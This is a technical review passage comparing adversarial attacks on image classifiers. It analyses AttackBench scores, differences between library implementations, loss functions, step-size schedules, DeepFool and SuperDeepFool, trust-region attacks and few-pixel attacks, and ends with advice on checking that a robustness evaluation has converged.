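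The CIFAR-10 tests covered 6 attack implementations for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L∞. Running all 102 on five networks gives 510 experiments. For ImageNet, the researchers dropped some implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10 and ran 35 on each of four networks, for another 140. That makes 650 in total, but the paper reports 815 and doesn't explain the difference.

### What cheap attacks give up

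The table compares the highest-ranked attack for each norm on CIFAR-10 with some of those that need the least computation. FGM is the version of FGSM for other norms. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and APGD-T is its targeted version, which tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. Pass counts are averages per image.

| Norm | Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Success rate | Global optimality |
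|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 999 | 999 | 100% | 98.4% |
| L0 | VFGA | 388 | 18 | 94.4% | 80.2% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 995 | 995 | 99.8% | 93.2% |
| L1 | FGM | 40 | 20 | 97.7% | 28.0% |
| L2 | DDN | 998 | 998 | 100% | 92.9% |
| L2 | DeepFool (Foolbox) | 256 | 255 | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| L∞ | APGD-T | 629 | 584 | 100% | 97.6% |
| L∞ | FGSM | 40 | 20 | 97.6% | 62.9% |

The low-compute attacks fooled the classifier on nearly every image, so their low scores mostly reflect larger perturbations. VFGA scores closest to the top attack because it changes few pixel values and stops as soon as the label changes. On ImageNet, its success rate fell to 63.6% even though it used more than twice as many passes.

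DeepFool's average of 255 backward passes is misleading because the attack used 997, almost the whole allowance, against the network with the certified defence and averaged only 69 against the other four. Its score also varied widely. On the undefended network it reached 67.2% with 80 backward passes, while DDN reached 98.0% with 1,000. On the network with unreliable gradients it scored 0.9%, which means it fooled the classifier only with very large perturbations.

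Some attacks can score well with few passes. TrustRegion is in neither the top five nor the bottom five for any norm, but its average score on CIFAR-10 under L∞ was 81.4%, with about 82 forward and 50 backward passes. APGD-T scored 16 points higher but used nine times as many passes. On one of the networks trained on attacked images, a version of TrustRegion reached 91.4% with 23 backward passes. Under L2, however, it fooled the same network on fewer than 40% of the images.

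AttackBench allows every attack 2,000 passes, but some attacks use fewer. DeepFool used about 500 on average, even with the certified defence included. Its score measures image quality when DeepFool stops by itself. To find out whether DDN would do better with the same amount of computing, an experimenter would have to limit DDN to about 500 passes.

Attacks that use the same number of passes can also differ greatly in running time. For L∞ on CIFAR-10, I-FGSM from the library Foolbox took 692 seconds and PGD from the library AdvLib took 282 seconds, although each used 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. With images processed one at a time, the two attacks took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. The gap is probably because only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own ε. The other libraries probably have to split the batch while searching for the smallest budget, which leaves much of the processor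 idle.

Readers also can't get the time per pass by dividing the listed time by the listed passes in the main results. The pass counts are averages over the networks, but the times match those on the slowest network. For example, the 292 seconds listed for σ-zero is its time on one CIFAR-10 network, while on another it took 4.3 seconds.

### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. The table compares implementations of the same attack. The Foolbox scores are averages over the individual networks.

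| Attack | Data and norm | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | CIFAR-10, L1 | Original, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| I-FGSM | CIFAR-10, L2 | Foolbox, 88.3% | ART, 22.6% |
| FMN | CIFAR-10, L2 | AdvLib, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| APGD | ImageNet, L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original, 36.2% |
| APGD | ImageNet, L∞ | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original, 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues trace APGD's poor L1 result in ART to its default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original code. The restarts use up passes at each ε, so the search ends before it tries smaller values of ε. This is probably only part of the explanation, because ART's version used an average of 1,176 passes, well below the limit, and still scored 77.5% under L∞ with the same restarts. The original code also has a special version of APGD for L1.

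On ImageNet, the original code is weaker than AdvLib's. It used cross-entropy as its loss, whereas AdvLib used a loss based on differences between logits. Some versions of C&W and of another attack, FAB, compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do. Other programs crash, such as TorchAttacks' DeepFool, which can fail when it processes several images together.

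Rounding may determine which attack ranks first under L2. AdvLib has two versions of DDN, one labelled "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation". The NQ version averages 92.9% over the five CIFAR-10 networks and the ordinary version 88.5%. The largest gap on a single network is 82.4% versus 98.0%. If NQ does mean that the perturbation isn't rounded, DDN ranks first only because it can use fractional pixel values. With rounding, it would fall below the other four attacks in the top five, unless rounding lowered their scores as much.

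Some scores for failed implementations can't be correct. TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended CIFAR-10 network under L2. Its success rate was 5.2%, about the network's error rate on clean images, so it evidently didn't fool the network on any additional images. The formula gives such an attack a score of zero, but the published score is 66.2%. This casts doubt on other scores that come with low success rates, possibly including the 71.2% for VFGA on ImageNet, but not on those of the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

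### What the leading attacks have in common

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient so that step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Many also shrink their steps during the run, and no first-place attack uses a fixed step size. Fewer of the top-ranked attacks use momentum or the Adam optimiser.

These patterns come from comparing whole attacks that differ in many ways at once, so they don't show how much each feature contributes. Attacks can also score well without shrinking their steps. I-FGSM and PGD, which normally keep their step size constant, reached 94.6% and 93.2% under L∞ on CIFAR-10, though the search over ε may have made up for some of the disadvantage of constant steps.

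The best attack also depends on the network. Under L2, ALMA ranked first on one of the CIFAR-10 networks trained on attacked images and tied for first on the undefended one. But it scored only 37.6% on the network with unreliable gradients and 62.5% on the other network trained on attacked images, which kept it out of the top five overall. DDN never scored below 83% and tied with APGD for first overall at 92.9%. Someone testing a single undefended network has little reason to prefer DDN to ALMA.

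### A reference that can move

The reference contains only what the tested attacks found, so every score may be too high. Suppose a new attack in the five-image example reaches distances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. This lowers ε₀ to 1.0 and the reference area to 0.42. Attack A's images don't change, but its score falls from 0.925 to (0.8 − 0.62)/(0.8 − 0.42), or about 0.47.

The L0 reference is the least reliable because it comes from only six implementations of five attacks. σ-zero's score of 98.4% means it found the smallest perturbation of any tested attack, or nearly so, on most images, but these perturbations may still be well above the true minimum. Members of the AttackBench team also helped design σ-zero, DDN and FMN. The default settings and public code limit the room for bias, and σ-zero leads FMN by a large margin on CIFAR-10 (13 points), but a test by an outside group would be stronger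 evidence.

Contributors can add a new attack to the ranking without rerunning the old ones. AttackBench identifies each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, and stores the distances under that code. When a contributor uploads the distances for a new attack, the program updates the reference and all the scores. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaderboard as continuously updated, but the paper covers the same 102 implementations and nine networks and gives no new ranking. In September 2025, AttackBench's project page still described 20 attacks and 102 implementations. The published ranking therefore mainly compares attacks that existed by early 2024.

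The score is also limited by the norm, which only loosely reflects how visible the change is. The same formulas would work with LPIPS as the distance, but the wrapper would then have to keep the image with the lowest LPIPS instead of the lowest norm.

### Rankings with fewer passes

A limit of 2,000 passes favours attacks that improve slowly but for a long time. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful test of this because it compares its attack with rival attacks at both 1,000 and 100 iterations. The attack is designed to minimise the L0 norm, which counts the changed pixel values. This norm has no useful gradient because raising the change to a pixel value from 0.10 to 0.11, for example, leaves the count the same.

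*σ-zero* therefore replaces the count with a smooth approximation. A common choice is to count a change δ as δ²/(δ² + σ), where σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.001 counts as 0.001. The attack first searches for a misclassified image, then reduces the approximate count. If the image stops fooling the classifier, the attack resumes the search. It also sets changes below a threshold to zero and adjusts that threshold during the run.

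The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained to resist L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values each. BBadv is a variant of BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the class boundary towards the original.

| Attack | Median values changed, 1,000 iterations | Median values changed, 100 iterations | Success within 50 values, 1,000 iterations | Success within 50 values, 100 iterations | Passes in the 100-iteration run |
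|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 13 | 18 | 94.2% | 86.0% | 200 |
| BBadv | 16 | 17 | 93.0% | 90.1% | 210 |
| VFGA | 25 | 26 | 74.2% | 74.1% | 730 |
| FMN | 26 | 27 | 73.7% | 69.8% | 200 |
| PDPGD | 66 | 3,057 | 41.0% | 14.3% | 200 |

σ-zero changed the fewest values with 1,000 iterations, but BBadv did better than it on both measures with 100. The designers tested six CIFAR-10 networks, including an undefended one. σ-zero's median was lower than BBadv's on all six with 1,000 iterations, but with 100 it was lower on only three, tied on one and higher on two. AttackBench's L0 ranking can't show this reversal because it doesn't include BBadv.

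The designers concluded that σ-zero remains effective with 100 iterations because it still fooled the classifier on every image. But that success rate doesn't limit how many values the attack can change, and within 50 values σ-zero lost eight percentage points. Its advantage in time is much clearer. On the ResNet-18, 100 iterations took σ-zero an average of 0.04 seconds per image and BBadv 0.35 seconds. In 0.35 seconds σ-zero could run roughly 500 iterations, which might be enough to regain its lead over BBadv.

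In the shorter run, PDPGD, which leads AttackBench's L1 ranking on CIFAR-10, changed almost every value in the image. FMN's median barely changed, but its success rate fell from 100% to 80.7%. VFGA's results hardly changed because it stops by itself, but it used more than three times as many passes as FMN in the shorter run.

The ranking of the attacks can also reverse from one network to another. In another test, the attacks could change at most 24 values and stopped once they succeeded. On the undefended network, sPGDp, a sparse version of PGD, fooled the classifier on 99.8% of the images with an average of about 20 passes, while σ-zero needed about 220 passes for 99.2%. On a larger network trained to resist L2 attacks, σ-zero succeeded on 75.6% of the images with 660 passes, and sPGDp on 63.7% with 800.

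A ranking for short runs therefore needs its own experiment, for example with limits of 20, 200 and 2,000 passes. Each attack needs a separate run for each limit, because an attack that shrinks its steps over 1,000 iterations still takes large steps at iteration 100, and its image at that point is worse than one from a run planned for 100 iterations. The search over ε also needs adjusting. If ten trials share 200 passes, PGD gets only about ten iterations per trial, and fewer trials with more iterations each might find a smaller perturbation.

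## What makes one attack reach misclassification sooner

When an attack can use only 20 passes, each gradient step has to reduce the margin as much as possible. The size of that reduction depends on the loss, the rule that turns the gradient into a step, and how well a linear approximation predicts the margin after the step. Several choices that cause misclassification sooner also produce a larger perturbation.

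### The cross-entropy gradient

For a targeted attack with target class c, the cross-entropy loss is

J = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Differentiating with respect to the image gives Σₘ pₘ∇zₘ − ∇z_c. Since the probabilities add up to one, this is the same as

∇J = Σₘ pₘ (∇zₘ − ∇z_c), summed over all classes m other than c

The attack moves the image against this gradient. Each term lowers the logit of one competing class and raises the target's, weighted by the competitor's current probability. These weights add up to 1 − p_c.

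Ozbulak and colleagues divide the attack into three regions. In the first, the network gives some class r other than the target c a probability of at least 0.9. The gradient is then close to ∇z_r − ∇z_c, so each step pushes the current class down and the target up. In the second, no class reaches 0.9, and the weights on the logit gradients shrink as the target gains probability. In the third, the target has a probability of at least 0.9, and the gradient approaches zero. The borders are a convention, since 1 − p_c falls smoothly and is still 0.1 when the target reaches 0.9.

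An untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct class y, and the same derivation gives weights that add up to 1 − p_y. Its gradient is therefore weakest at the start, when the network is most confident. With only two classes, robin and wren, the weights mirror each other:

| Probability of "robin" | Weight when targeting "wren" | Weight when moving away from "robin" | Weight with the logit difference |
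|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

The last column is for a loss equal to the difference between the two logits, as in C&W. Its gradient doesn't fade, so the attack can keep widening the margin long after the image is misclassified, until the margin reaches the chosen κ. This makes the misclassification more confident but doesn't make it happen sooner.

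In this two-class case, all three gradients point the same way and differ only in length, which an attack discards when it takes the gradient's sign or rescales it. For such an attack, the choice of loss can affect speed only through other classes, which change the gradient's direction, or through rounding errors.

With steps of equal size, Ozbulak and colleagues found that their plain logit loss was slower than cross-entropy. The direction of the steps explains this, because the plain logit loss raises the target class's logit without pushing down the current class's. Direction explains less well why their multi-target logit loss was slower still. In the first region, that loss uses the same two logit gradients as cross-entropy, so its slowness must come from how the experiment weighted them or from what happened later in the attack. Cross-entropy also flipped the label with the smallest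 total L2 perturbation of the four losses.

Taking the sign of the gradient keeps it usable for longer as it shrinks, because even a tiny entry produces a full step. This stops working once the computer rounds the entry to zero. In a toy problem with two rings of points, Ozbulak and colleagues found that the sign enlarged the area with a usable gradient but left a zone in the middle of the target region where the gradient was exactly zero. An experimenter who records only the first misclassification can ignore this problem, since the gradient reaches zero after the network has become confident of the target.

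### Rounding errors in the gradient

Untargeted attacks have the same problem before the image is misclassified. If the correct class leads the only other class by 20 logits, 1 − p_y is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. 32-bit floating-point numbers just below one are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds p_y to exactly one, and the part of the gradient that should lower the correct class's logit vanishes. At a lead of about 104 logits, the exponential for the other class also rounds to zero, and the rest of the gradient vanishes too.

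Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, propose to rescale the logits before computing the loss. They divide all logits by the gap Δ between the two highest and multiply them by a number t, so that the two highest then differ by exactly t. The division treats Δ as a constant, so it adds no gradient of its own. Before the flip, the weight on the gradient that matters most, that of the gap between the top two classes, becomes

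(t/Δ) · (1 − p₁)

where p₁ is the rescaled probability of the top class. The largest possible relative rounding error is inversely proportional to this weight. If t is very small, the first factor makes the weight small, and if t is very large, the second does. An older loss, MIFPE, sets t to 1. The new one, T-MIFPE, computes the best t at every iteration.

With two classes, the best t solves t = 1 + e⁻ᵗ, which gives about 1.28. The weight at t = 1 is only 3% below the maximum, so the improvement over MIFPE was small, as expected. Yu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 untargeted iterations with each loss, while AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, used at least 4,900. The table shows robust accuracy, which is lower for stronger attacks.

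| Network | Cross-entropy | C&W loss | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-70-16 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, "neural level sets" defence | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.22% |
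| MNIST, small network trained with PGD | 93.06% | 93.19% | 93.08% | 93.07% | 90.85% |

The network with the level-set defence classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Cross-entropy lowered this by only about 2 percentage points, while the other losses in the table lowered it by about 41. A vanishing gradient would produce this difference. On most of the other networks, the gain over cross-entropy was between one and four percentage points. The last row contradicts the paper's statement that the rescaled losses always beat cross-entropy, but the margin is too small to matter. In the MMA row, a gap of seven points remained even after 100 iterations with a better loss. On ImageNet, the rival attack GAMA-PGD did slightly better than T-MIFPE on both networks, with 29.72% on the ResNet-50.

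These results don't prove that rounding causes the smaller gaps, because rescaling also changes how the loss weights the wrong classes, and therefore the direction of the step. Running ordinary cross-entropy with 64-bit numbers would separate the two effects. If rounding is the cause, the extra precision alone should close most of the gap.

These results are consistent with those of Ozbulak and colleagues, who found cross-entropy fastest. A loss can flip most images quickly and still fail on the hardest ones. Ozbulak and colleagues used targeted attacks, so the gradient was strong at the start, and they averaged the step at which the prediction first flipped over ordinary images on an undefended network. Yu and colleagues counted the images that resisted for 100 iterations on defended networks.

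### Sign steps and rescaled gradients

An attack can take the sign of each gradient entry or rescale the whole gradient to a fixed length. Either rule prevents a small gradient from producing a small step. Which rule is faster depends on which norm the experimenter holds equal for both, as the four-pixel example showed.

The two leave different marks on the image. A sign step moves every pixel value by the same amount, including those that hardly affect the label. This keeps the largest change small, and Ozbulak and colleagues found that sign-based images had by far the smallest L∞ distance at the flip. The price is a pattern spread over the whole picture, which another network can learn to recognise. They trained networks to separate attacked images from genuine ones, and measured how many attacked images each network identified:

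| Detector | Plain cross-entropy gradient | Sign of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30% | 94% |
| ResNet-18 | 79% | 96% |
| ResNet-152 | 94% | 99% |

The gap nearly closes with a more powerful detector. The test is also weak evidence about human viewers, who may not notice a pattern that a network detects easily.

### Step size and momentum

A large fixed step gets an easy image misclassified quickly but can jump over a small region where the classifier is wrong. Suppose the classifier errs only when a certain pixel value has risen by between 0.025 and 0.035. An attack with a step of 0.02 raises the value by 0.02, then by 0.04 in total, then returns to 0.02, and could alternate between the two forever. If it halves the step after returning to 0.02, the next step reaches 0.03 and the image is misclassified.

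Many attacks therefore begin with large steps and shrink them. Yu and colleagues used

αᵢ = ε · (1 + cos(πi/100))

for iteration i of 100. The step is about 2ε at the start, ε halfway through and 0.05ε at iteration 90. PGD-Imp does the opposite and begins with tiny steps, because its aim is to stop close to the original image. Shrinking steps help to find an error on a difficult image within a fixed budget, while growing steps reduce the damage at the first flip.

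A fixed schedule shrinks the step whether or not the attack is still making progress. APGD, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced, checks first. For an L∞ budget ε and N iterations, it works as follows:

```
η ← 2ε
for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1:
    z ← Π(x[k] + η · sign(gradient of the loss at x[k]))
    if k = 0:
        x[1] ← z
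    else:
        x[k+1] ← Π(x[k] + 0.75 · (z − x[k]) + 0.25 · (x[k] − x[k−1]))
    keep the image with the highest loss so far as x_best
    if k + 1 is a checkpoint and either
        (a) fewer than 75% of the steps since the last
            checkpoint raised the loss, or
        (b) η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and
            the highest loss has not risen since then:
            η ← η / 2
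            x[k+1] ← x_best
```

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and the gaps between checkpoints then narrow. In a run of 100 iterations they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Condition (a) detects an attack that keeps jumping back and forth, and condition (b) detects one that has stopped improving. Returning to the best image lets the smaller steps start from the most promising place.

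APGD's step-halving rule can't affect images that flip within the first 22 steps, which is most images on an undefended network. How soon they flip depends on the initial step of 2ε. The budget is only 2ε wide, so this step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to the edge of the budget, wherever it started, and is in effect a full FGSM step. It flips easy images at step 1, but with about the lowest PSNR that the budget allows, even if a tenth of the change would have been enough. The halving rule helps later, on images that ordinary PGD might never flip.

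The line with 0.75 and 0.25 adds momentum, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step. Its main effect is to reduce zigzagging. If the gradient reverses at every step, the movements settle at 0.6 times the length they would have without momentum. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, momentum doesn't change their length, so the attack doesn't accelerate.

The older momentum attack, MI-FGSM, adds up gradients instead of movements:

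gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁, and then xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

MI-FGSM moves each pixel value by at most α per step, so its momentum can't reduce the number of steps along a straight path to the decision boundary. Momentum can also delay a change of direction. With μ = 1, a pixel value that has had four equal upward gradients keeps rising for three more steps after the gradient reverses at the same size. Researchers use MI-FGSM mostly because its images transfer better to other models, which is separate from its speed on the model under attack.

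### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

PGD moves by the same amount whether the margin is 20 or 0.01. DeepFool uses the margin to calculate how far to go. Let f(x) be the margin. For a small perturbation r,

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · r

DeepFool looks for the shortest r, in L2, that brings the right-hand side to zero. Any part of r at right angles to the gradient adds length without changing the margin, so r must be a multiple of the gradient. Setting r = −a∇f and solving for a gives

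r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

In the four-pixel example, with weights 9, 1, 1 and 1 and a margin of 2.9, the squared length of the gradient is 84. DeepFool's step is −2.9/84 times the weights, which lowers the first pixel by 0.311 and each of the others by 0.035. This one step reaches the boundary exactly, with an L2 size of 2.9/√84, or 0.316. The smallest sign perturbation that reaches the boundary has an L2 size of 0.483. Programs usually lengthen DeepFool's result slightly, for example by 2%, because an image on the boundary is not yet misclassified.

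With more than two classes, DeepFool calculates the distance f/‖∇f‖₂ to the boundary with each other class and moves towards the nearest boundary, so each iteration needs several gradients.

On a curved boundary, DeepFool must repeat the step, much as Newton's method repeats a linear approximation to find where a function equals zero. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) shows why few repetitions are enough. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, the margin left after a step is at most β/2 times the square of the step's length, so making a step ten times shorter makes this bound a hundred times smaller. The paper reports that DeepFool typically needs fewer than four iterations on modern classifiers.

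The first misclassified image an attack finds is often farther from the original than it needs to be. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that many still fooled a ResNet-18 at around 90% of their length. Those perturbations had overshot the decision boundary, since one that ended exactly on it would fail as soon as it was shortened.

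DeepFool's perturbations also pointed in the wrong direction. The shortest path to a smooth decision boundary meets it at a right angle, which makes the path parallel to the gradient there, so the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and that gradient should be 1. DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a Wide ResNet-28-10.

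A line search easily corrects the excess length without another gradient. It keeps the direction and tries shorter lengths, halving the interval between a length that fails and one that works. Ten forward passes narrow the interval to about a thousandth of the original length. On the Wide ResNet, this reduced DeepFool's perturbation from 0.19 to 0.16, and on three networks trained on attacked images it reduced the perturbation by 15% to 19%. The search improves image quality without affecting the first-flip step, but its passes should count toward the attack's total.

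### SuperDeepFool's correction

SuperDeepFool (SDF) corrects the direction as well:

1. Run DeepFool until the label changes, and call the result x̃.
2. Compute w, the gradient at x̃ of the new class's logit minus that of the original class. It is at right angles to the boundary near x̃.
3. Go back to the original image x₀ and move along w by the part of the perturbation that points in that direction: x = x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀) · w / ‖w‖₂²] w.
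4. If the classifier still gives x the original label, repeat from step 1, starting at x.

Suppose DeepFool changes two pixels by 0.3 and 0.4, a distance of 0.5, and w points only along the second pixel. The correction drops the change to the first pixel and keeps the 0.4. If the boundary is flat, the new point is as close to the boundary as x̃ was, but the perturbation is 20% shorter. If the boundary curves, the new point may be classified correctly again, and DeepFool continues from there.

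Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried alternating the two operations in other ways. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool alone reached a median L2 perturbation of 0.15 with 14 gradients. Alternating one DeepFool step with one correction gave 0.13 with 22 gradients, while one step followed by three corrections gave 0.14 with 26. They suspect that repeated corrections undo progress towards the boundary. Correcting only after DeepFool had reached a wrong label gave the smallest perturbation, 0.10, but took 32 gradients, more than twice as many as DeepFool alone.

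The next table shows the main comparison on two undefended networks, a Wide ResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Every attack fooled the network on at least 97% of the images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, median L2 | CIFAR-10, gradients | ImageNet, median L2 | ImageNet, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| SDF | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
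| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| C&W | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |

SDF's perturbations were about a third as long as DeepFool's, and it used less than twice as many gradients. Its lead over the other attacks is harder to judge because SDF stops by itself, whereas the researchers set the other run lengths, 100 and 1,000 iterations, in advance. The table doesn't show what ALMA would have found in 25 iterations.

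Another experiment suggests that ALMA can perform much worse when its run is short. On a defended MNIST network, cutting ALMA from 1,000 iterations to 100 made its median perturbation four times as large. With all 1,000, it found smaller perturbations than SDF (1.26 compared with 1.37), but SDF used only 52 gradients. SDF's advantage is smaller in running time than in gradient count. On the undefended Wide ResNet, SDF took 0.48 seconds and FMN took 1.42, a factor of three, compared with a factor of four in gradients.

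SDF can also speed up AutoAttack. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the slowest of its four attacks, the targeted version of APGD, with SDF limited to 10 iterations, and shrank any perturbation that exceeded the budget. This cut the average number of gradient computations by a factor of 1.3 to 2.9 on six defended CIFAR-10 networks. They describe the result as "up to three times faster", but the factor was at most 1.4 on three of the six networks.

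The effect on measured robust accuracy varied by network. On one network it rose from 67.6% to 68.4% because the faster set of attacks missed some errors. On two others it fell by about four points, which is hard to reconcile with a separate check in which SDF and targeted APGD fooled nearly the same images. A safer variant runs SDF before the four original attacks. SDF quickly fools the easy images and leaves only the rest for the slower attacks, so the only risk is a longer evaluation. This variant was up to twice as fast as the original.

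### Trust regions and curvature

Linear approximations work best when the gradient's direction barely changes between the image and the decision boundary. One measure of curvature divides the largest rate at which the gradient can turn by the gradient's length. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found an average of 74 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 4.3 for one trained on images made with DDN. But a network with lower curvature doesn't necessarily misclassify sooner. On ImageNet, DeepFool needed 34 gradients against a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images and 23 against an undefended one, probably because the perturbation had to be more than four times as long.

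*Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the size of each step according to how accurately the attack predicted the effect of the last one. A radius around the current image limits how far each step can go. The attack uses the gradient to predict how much a step will change the gap between the correct class and a chosen wrong class, takes the step, and divides the actual change by the predicted one. If the ratio is above 0.9, it multiplies the radius by a factor greater than one. If the ratio is below 0.5, it divides the radius by the same factor. Otherwise the radius stays the same. For example, if the attack predicts that the gap will fall by 0.60 and it falls by 0.57, the ratio is 0.95 and the next step can be larger. If the gap falls by only 0.24, the ratio is 0.40 and the radius shrinks.

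On the linear four-pixel classifier every prediction is exact, so the radius always grows. Suppose it starts at 0.05 in L∞ and doubles each time. The margin falls from 2.9 to 2.3, then 1.1, then −1.3, so the label flips at step 3, after a total change of 0.35 per pixel. Fixed steps of 0.05 take five steps but change each pixel by only 0.25. Growing steps flip the label sooner but overshoot more, which is one reason the method caps the radius.

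The trust-region attack's headline speed-up over C&W is 37 times, measured on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, it brought accuracy below 0.1% in 1.02 seconds, about 26 times faster than C&W's 27.04 seconds. Much of this difference arises because C&W searches for the best weight and keeps iterating after the image is misclassified, while the trust-region attack stops at the first misclassified image. Ozbulak and colleagues also attribute C&W's slowness to its search rather than its loss.

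Yao and colleagues measured the damage as the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the image. The table gives their L2 results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Average perturbation | Largest perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.80% | 5.60% |
| C&W | 0.62% | 3.12% |
| Trust region, fixed radius | 0.66% | 3.97% |
| Trust region, adaptive radius | 0.66% | 3.96% |

The trust-region attack's perturbations are almost as small as C&W's on average, but 27% larger on the hardest image. Adapting the radius barely affected image quality here, so its benefit must be speed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is even faster if the size of the perturbation doesn't matter.

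Yao and colleagues also describe a version of their attack that includes curvature in its prediction. The linear version is sufficient for networks built from ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, because the logits have zero curvature almost everywhere. Networks with smooth units such as Swish do have curvature, and the second-order attack needed fewer iterations on them. However, each iteration requires additional passes to calculate how the gradient changes, which Yao and colleagues say takes a great deal of computation, so the attack could take longer to run even with fewer iterations.

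### Attacks on a few pixels

An attack that may change only a few pixels has to choose them. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) ranks them by their effect on every class. Let F_j be the network's output for class j and t the target. The score of pixel value i is

Sᵢ = |∂F_t/∂xᵢ| · |Σⱼ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, with the sum over all classes other than t

JSMA scores pairs of pixel values and recalculates the scores at each iteration. A pair scores zero if raising its values would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form about 4.7 million pairs, and a 224 by 224 colour image has about 11 billion pairs.

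*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the scores with two gradients. One lowers the current class and, if the attack is targeting a particular wrong class, strongly raises that class. The other lowers the current class and raises all the others equally. FastJSMA scales the two gradients, adds them, and changes only the pixels with the largest totals. It targets the most likely wrong classes in turn, up to the square root of the number of classes, and stops at the first success. If all fail, it makes one last attempt without a target. With 100 classes, it makes at most 10 targeted attempts and one untargeted attempt, which require up to 22 gradients if it computes both afresh each time.

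Gao and colleagues report that FastJSMA achieves success rates comparable to JSMA's in 2.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100. JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet, but FastJSMA didn't. FastJSMA's calculation is better described as an approximation of JSMA's than as the mathematical equivalent they claim, because it adds two quantities where JSMA multiplies them, and it ranks pixels singly instead of in pairs. It may therefore choose different pixels.

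Part of FastJSMA's speed-up may also come from comparing it with a version of JSMA that does unnecessary computation. Gao and colleagues define JSMA's outputs as probabilities. These add up to one, so a change that raises the target's probability lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount. The two factors in the score are then equal, and one backward pass, for the target's probability, gives the scores of all pixels. The best pair is the two pixels with the highest derivatives, so JSMA needs neither the gradients of the other classes nor the search through millions of pairs. This shortcut doesn't work if the program uses logits. A stronger test of FastJSMA would be to compare it with VFGA at the same number of changed pixels. VFGA averaged 18 backward passes on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench.

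## Choosing attacks and step budgets for a robustness evaluation

An attack's failure on an image doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because a longer run or a different attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network would classify correctly under every permitted perturbation. If the network still classifies 60 of 100 images correctly after 20 steps of PGD but only 45 after 1,000 steps, its true robust accuracy is at most 45%, and the 20-step result was at least 15 points too high.

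Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) warn in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that such an upper bound can be arbitrarily loose. A certified defence also gives a lower bound, but at the time the proofs did not scale to ImageNet, so evaluators of large networks had only the upper bound.

Fooling speed matters in an evaluation mainly because every evaluator has to stop the attack at some point. A network that slows the attack will look more robust at that point, even if more steps would have fooled it.

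### Checking that an attack has converged

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting the success rate against the number of iterations, at least for a few images, and running the attack until the curve is flat. The evaluator then doubles the number of iterations, and if the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. The 7-step PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues would have failed this test, since 20 steps lowered their network's accuracy further.

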